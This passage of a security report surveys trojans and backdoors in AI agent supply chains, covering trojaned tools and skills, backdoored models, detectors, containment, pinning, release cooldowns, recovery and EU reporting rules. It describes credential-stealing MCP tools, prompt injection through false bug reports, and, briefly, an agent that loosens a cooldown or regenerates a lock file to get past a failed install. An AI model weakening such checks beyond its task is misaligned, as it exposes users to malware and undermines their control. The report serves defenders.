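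GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 detected many attacks from the traffic, but they mistook routine messages between machines on a local network for reconnaissance. ShieldNet had learned what normal agent traffic looks like. When Yuan and colleagues scored each run instead of each tool, ShieldNet had an F1 of 0.995 and a false positive rate of 0.8%. It also did well on types of server that weren't in its training data, and scored 0.949–0.982 on three attacks it hadn't seen.

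At a false positive rate of 0.8%, ShieldNet would still raise about 80 false alarms in 10,000 harmless runs. Its mistakes mostly involved tools that legitimately send data to outside services, such as one for posting on social media. The researchers suggest listing the services each tool is supposed to contact.

ShieldNet can also monitor traffic live. With its default settings, it raised an alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack finished, by which time stolen data would already have been sent out. Checking smaller batches of events cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised the false positive rate from 2.9% to 16.5%.

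The most important limit is that every payload in the benchmark ran at every call, so the results don't cover attacks that are delayed, conditional, or leak data slowly. ShieldNet monitors tools during real use, so it could in principle catch a delayed payload when it activates, even if no one knows the trigger.

Tools running on remote servers and purely local attacks, such as deleting files, were also out of scope. Postmark-mcp might also have gone undetected, because its extra recipient was part of a normal request to the expected service.

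### Whether a detector works on another model

Companies often use several AI models and replace them frequently, so a detector trained on one model has to work on others. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested this with 1,198 records of agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half the records came from normal runs and half from runs with a simulated backdoor.

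The detectors used 51 measurements of each run, such as the length of each step, the order of tool calls and the amount of data going in and out. Sanna trained one detector on each of six models and tested every detector on all six. Average accuracy was 92.7% on the model a detector had trained on and 49.2% on the others, which is no better than chance because half the records were normal.

Timing was a large part of the problem. Half of the timing measurements varied greatly between models, so a pause that was unusual for one could be normal for another. The models also ran on different companies' computers, so the detectors may have learned the speed of those computers as well as the models' behaviour.

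Training one detector on records from all six models raised its accuracy to 89.8%. Adding the model's identity as an input raised accuracy to 90.6%, or about two more correct classifications in a test set of about 240 records. Sanna presents this addition as the solution, but most of the improvement came from training on every model, which requires collecting new examples whenever a company adopts a new model.

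These figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. The backdoors came from malicious examples in the prompt and compromised tools, not from altered weights, and Sanna kept only backdoored runs that differed measurably from normal ones. Even at the reported accuracy, the best detector would produce more false alarms than most security teams could handle. Sanna estimates that if 1% of 10,000 daily sessions were backdoored, the detector would catch 93 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 703 harmless sessions.

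## Limiting the damage and recovering

If a trojan gets past every check, the harm it can do depends on which files, credentials and network connections it can reach. Whoever sets up the agent decides most of this access in advance. Truong-Le and colleagues call measures such as restricting it containment, and stress that they only limit what malicious content can do inside an agent and don't keep it out.

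### What each measure restrains

| Measure | Carriers it restrains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | All of them | Someone has to work out what each task needs, and the agent fails when the guess is too tight |
| Short-lived credentials | Packages, tools, skills and routers that steal secrets for later use | Long tasks can stop halfway when a credential expires |
| A separate environment for each tool | Packages, tools and scripts in skills | More setup, and tools can't easily share files |
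| A list of allowed network destinations | Packages, tools, scripts in skills and model files that run code | The agent can't browse freely or use a new service until someone adds it |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | Models, chat templates, routers and written instructions in skills | The agent has to wait for a person |

Narrowing an agent's permissions limits the damage most because a trojan, however it arrives, can't use access the agent doesn't have. If LiteLLM's agent platform had held a token that could only propose code changes, the attacker in October would still have had to get malicious code past a reviewer.

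Bhardwaj proposes that each skill declare the access it needs to each resource, on a scale from none to full control. Software can then compare the skill's contents with its declaration before anyone installs the skill. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, this check flagged about 250 of the malicious ones and none of the harmless ones. Bhardwaj also proves that a skill can't exceed its declared access if its environment enforces the declarations, but today's skill platforms don't enforce them. A skill that declares access to email and then misuses that access would still pass the check.

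Short-lived credentials protect against an attacker who tries to use them days after stealing them, but much less against malware that is still running. The TanStack attackers read a short-lived token from a build machine's memory, and the agent-framework stealer requested new ones from Azure.

Separate environments would have kept the compromised scanner from reaching LiteLLM's publishing token in March. Users have to check that each tool is isolated, because a harness's sandbox may not cover MCP servers.

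A network allowlist blocks uploads to an unfamiliar server, but not theft through a service the agent is supposed to use. Postmark-mcp sent the attacker blind copies of emails through Postmark itself, so an allowlist could not have blocked the theft without also blocking the tool.

Human approval is useful only if it is rare, because people who see many approval requests soon approve almost everything. The requests are better saved for actions nobody can undo, such as sending money, deleting data or publishing a release. Even then, approval won't expose a trojaned tool, because its calls look normal.

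These measures also do little about harm in the agent's finished work. The altered chat template that put a malicious line into a web application could have done so even if the agent had been perfectly isolated.

### The same malicious tool in two agents

Suppose a developer installs a tool that lists the bug reports in a GitHub repository. The lists are correct, but each time the tool is called, it also looks for credentials and tries to send them to an attacker.

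The first agent runs the tool on the developer's laptop, under the developer's account. The laptop holds SSH keys, cloud credentials, a GitHub token that can change every repository, and a token for publishing packages on PyPI. The second agent runs the tool in its own container with a single token, which can read bug reports in one repository and expires after an hour. The container can connect only to GitHub.

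| What the tool tries | Developer's full credentials | One read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Steal SSH keys and cloud credentials | Succeeds | Fails, because the container holds none |
| Contact the attacker's server | Succeeds | Fails, because the network list blocks it |
| Change the developer's code | Succeeds | Fails, because GitHub refuses the request |
| Publish a malicious package | Succeeds | Fails, because there is no publishing token |
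| Read the bug reports | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Give the model false bug reports | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last two rows matter if the bug reports are private, since private reports may describe unfixed security flaws. The tool might also leak the reports through GitHub, which the network list allows. A false bug report could contain a prompt injection that causes the model to misuse another tool, so the agent's other tools need limits as well.

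The second agent is less useful because it can't fix a bug or even close a report. The developer could add a separate tool for proposing fixes, with its own token and a person to approve each proposal. But cleaning up is far easier, because the second developer cancels one token that has probably expired already, while the first has to replace every credential on the laptop and check every repository and package those credentials could change.

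### Pinning every dependency

Pinning keeps a new malicious release out, but many projects pin only the packages they chose themselves. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of npm installations and found that pinning only those packages did not reduce exposure to malicious updates. It could even increase exposure in projects with at least 498 dependencies, counting indirect ones, and about a quarter of the GitHub repositories studied were that large. The paper attributes the increase to how npm chooses versions. Pinning also left projects with outdated and vulnerable packages for longer.

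A lock file records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. PyPI advises that it also contain a hash of each file, so that a substituted file fails the check even if its version number matches.

He et al. point out that lock files protect only the finished application, because a package can't pass its own lock file on to the projects that use it. When someone regenerates a lock file, any dependency with a flexible version requirement can also move to a newer release. A coding agent that regenerates the file to get past a failed installation may therefore install a version published that same morning.

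He and colleagues also simulated a collective approach. If 100 carefully chosen npm packages pinned their dependencies, malicious updates would spread nearly 30% less on average. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their full set of pinned versions on to their users.

The packages that skills install need pinning as well. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script names a package without specifying a version. A reviewer finds nothing because no malicious version exists yet. The attacker publishes one later, and the script installs it the next time it runs, even though the skill's own files haven't changed. Pinning the package would prevent this and take the skill's author almost no effort.

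### How long to wait before installing a release

Even a pinned project has to update eventually. A cooldown makes the package manager ignore releases younger than a set age, which gives other people time to find any malware. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine so that it applies to every installation, which would include those an agent starts.

Write *w* for the waiting period, *s* for the time between a release and the first sign of trouble, and *d* for the time from that sign to the release's removal. The wait keeps a malicious release out if:

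- *w* > *s* + *d*.

For many hijacked packages, both *s* and *d* are short. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives two examples from npm. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and people discovered them in about three hours. In an earlier attack, s1ngularity, the malicious packages were available for about four hours.

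| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal | Would a seven-day wait have been long enough? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| axios | About 3 hours | Yes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| s1ngularity | About 4 hours | Yes |
| Fake Paperclip skills | About 3 weeks | No |
| SolarWinds' Orion | About 9 months | No |

Evidence from larger sets of attacks also supports waiting before installing new releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and found that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. The study also tested an optional setting in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that rejects a release with weaker provenance than earlier ones. It flagged only 17 of the 41, and the attackers could have got 15 of those through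 by adding the missing evidence. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review by William Woodruff in which attackers had a window of less than a week in eight of ten supply chain attacks.

Registries now act quickly once someone reports malware. PyPI handled 66% of its 2025 malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). These figures leave out the time before anyone files a report, which can be much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a study of malicious packages from 2015 to 2019, includes one that went undetected for 1,216 days after an attacker took over an abandoned project.

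All this evidence comes from discovered attacks, so it overstates how quickly people find malicious packages in general.

### Objections to waiting

Datadog warns that as waiting before installing new releases becomes common, patient attackers may delay their payloads until the waiting period has passed, as dormant trojans already do. A waiting period therefore works well against malware that acts soon after release, but poorly against trojans that activate only in a particular year or on certain machines.

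Waiting also delays bug fixes and security patches. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) objects that users often need these urgently, and doubts that waiting works at all. The evidence from hijacked packages supports waiting reasonably well. Urgent patches are usually exempt. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default, and PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner that finds known vulnerabilities.

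Exceptions to a waiting period for new releases need care when agents install packages. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) describes how the security company introduced a one-week wait and let developers add their own exceptions, for instance for internal packages. That seems sensible for people, but an agent that can edit the same settings could exempt a package just because an installation failed. According to Santos-Grueiro, the default one-day wait in recent versions of pnpm also has an exception, since pnpm still installs a release less than a day old if no older one meets the project's requirements.

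Another complaint is that cooldowns are unfair. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait depend on others to install first, get hacked and raise the alarm. It adds that if everyone waited a week, the malware would surface a week later.

If everyone waited before installing new releases, trojans that reveal themselves only in real use would probably be discovered later. A user discovered the March attack on LiteLLM, for example, after their machine crashed. Waiting would probably make little difference to trojans that scanners can recognise, because security companies can examine a release as soon as it appears. In the telnyx case, reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine.

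Waiting before adopting new releases is still far from universal. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Only 135 adopted Dependabot's waiting period in the ten months after it became generally available, most often choosing seven days. None had abandoned it completely by the end of the study. Datadog found that half the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

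### Recovering after a trojan has run

Uninstalling the trojaned component is rarely enough, because its payload may already have copied credentials or installed something else. The order of the recovery steps also matters.

1. **Identify affected machines.** Search lock files, bills of materials and build logs for the malicious version, including the logs of temporary build machines that no longer exist. Disconnect every machine that ran it, but keep its disk and logs for investigators.
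2. **Replace credentials.** Do this from a clean machine, since malware on an infected one can steal the replacements. Cover everything the trojan could read, then confirm that the old credentials no longer work.
3. **Look for persistence.** Check for startup files, background services, scheduled jobs and unfamiliar accounts. On a machine with an agent, also check its standing instructions, stored memory, skills and MCP settings.
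4. **Rebuild from known-good versions.** Start with a clean system and install versions that predate the attack, checking their hashes.
5. **Warn downstream users.** Tell anyone who received software, data or access from the affected systems which versions and dates are involved.

Dealing with exposed credentials is an early step in recovery because thieves use them quickly. In March, attackers used LiteLLM's publishing token within five days of compromising Trivy. The most important step is to cancel the old credential, as LiteLLM learned in October from an exposed key that nobody had cancelled.

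Some trojans, such as DevGating and the skill that had the agent reinstall it, can survive a simple removal, so rebuilding a machine is safer than removing only the files investigators find.

To recover from a backdoored model, the developer has to rebuild from weights from a trusted source, because further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The developer also has to review code the model wrote and find any other models trained on its output. After a router attack, the user has to replace every credential that passed through the router and check the commands it delivered.

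A warning to downstream users can stop the next attack. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from developers' machines, use them to put malware in more packages, and steal tokens from the people who install those packages.

### How little of this researchers have tested

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 452 safeguards from 98 sources on attacks against AI agents. The sources linked a safeguard to a particular attack in 660 cases, but researchers had directly assessed only 278 of those links (42%).

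| Result for the link between safeguard and attack | Number of links |
|---|---|
| Strong protection | 32 |
| Partial protection | 107 |
| Limited protection | 139 |
| Not assessed | 382 |

Recovery has received the least attention. Of the 452 safeguards, 247 are meant to prevent attacks, 141 to detect them, 48 to contain the damage, 14 to repair what an attack has changed, and 2 to support recovery.

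The review covers every kind of attack on agents, so these figures don't measure protection against trojans specifically. Sorting the safeguards into types also involved judgement. The two people who did it agreed on the type in 69% of the cases they compared, then resolved their differences.

A safeguard can be strong even if it is untested. If GitHub refuses every change from a read-only token, even sophisticated malware can't use that token to make changes. It is much less certain that people will keep such limits in place when they get in the way. LiteLLM, for example, had relaxed its rule for approving releases in the week of the October release.

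### Who has to act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), now requires some companies to report these attacks. It covers "products with digital elements", which include software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of these products have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. An incident counts as severe if it has put malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or could do so, according to the Act's text as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13 - 26)*. A trojaned release of a commercial agent would qualify.

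According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident or an exploited vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability. The law firm Taylor Wessing says manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

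Manufacturers file reports through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic reports that the platform opened on the day the reporting duty began but could not accept voluntary reports (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). An outside researcher who found a trojan would therefore still have to contact the registry or the manufacturer.

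Much of the software that agents rely on is free and has no manufacturer in the ordinary sense. The Act has a separate category, called stewards, for organisations that support open-source projects. Markovic says the reporting duty applies to them from 11 December 2027, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* also describes this duty as not yet in force.

Guidance from NIST and OWASP is voluntary unless a customer or employer requires developers to follow it. Bhardwaj notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses the risks of third-party AI components. Truong-Le and colleagues cite the supply chain entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications when they recommend fixed versions, repeated checks and warnings to downstream users.
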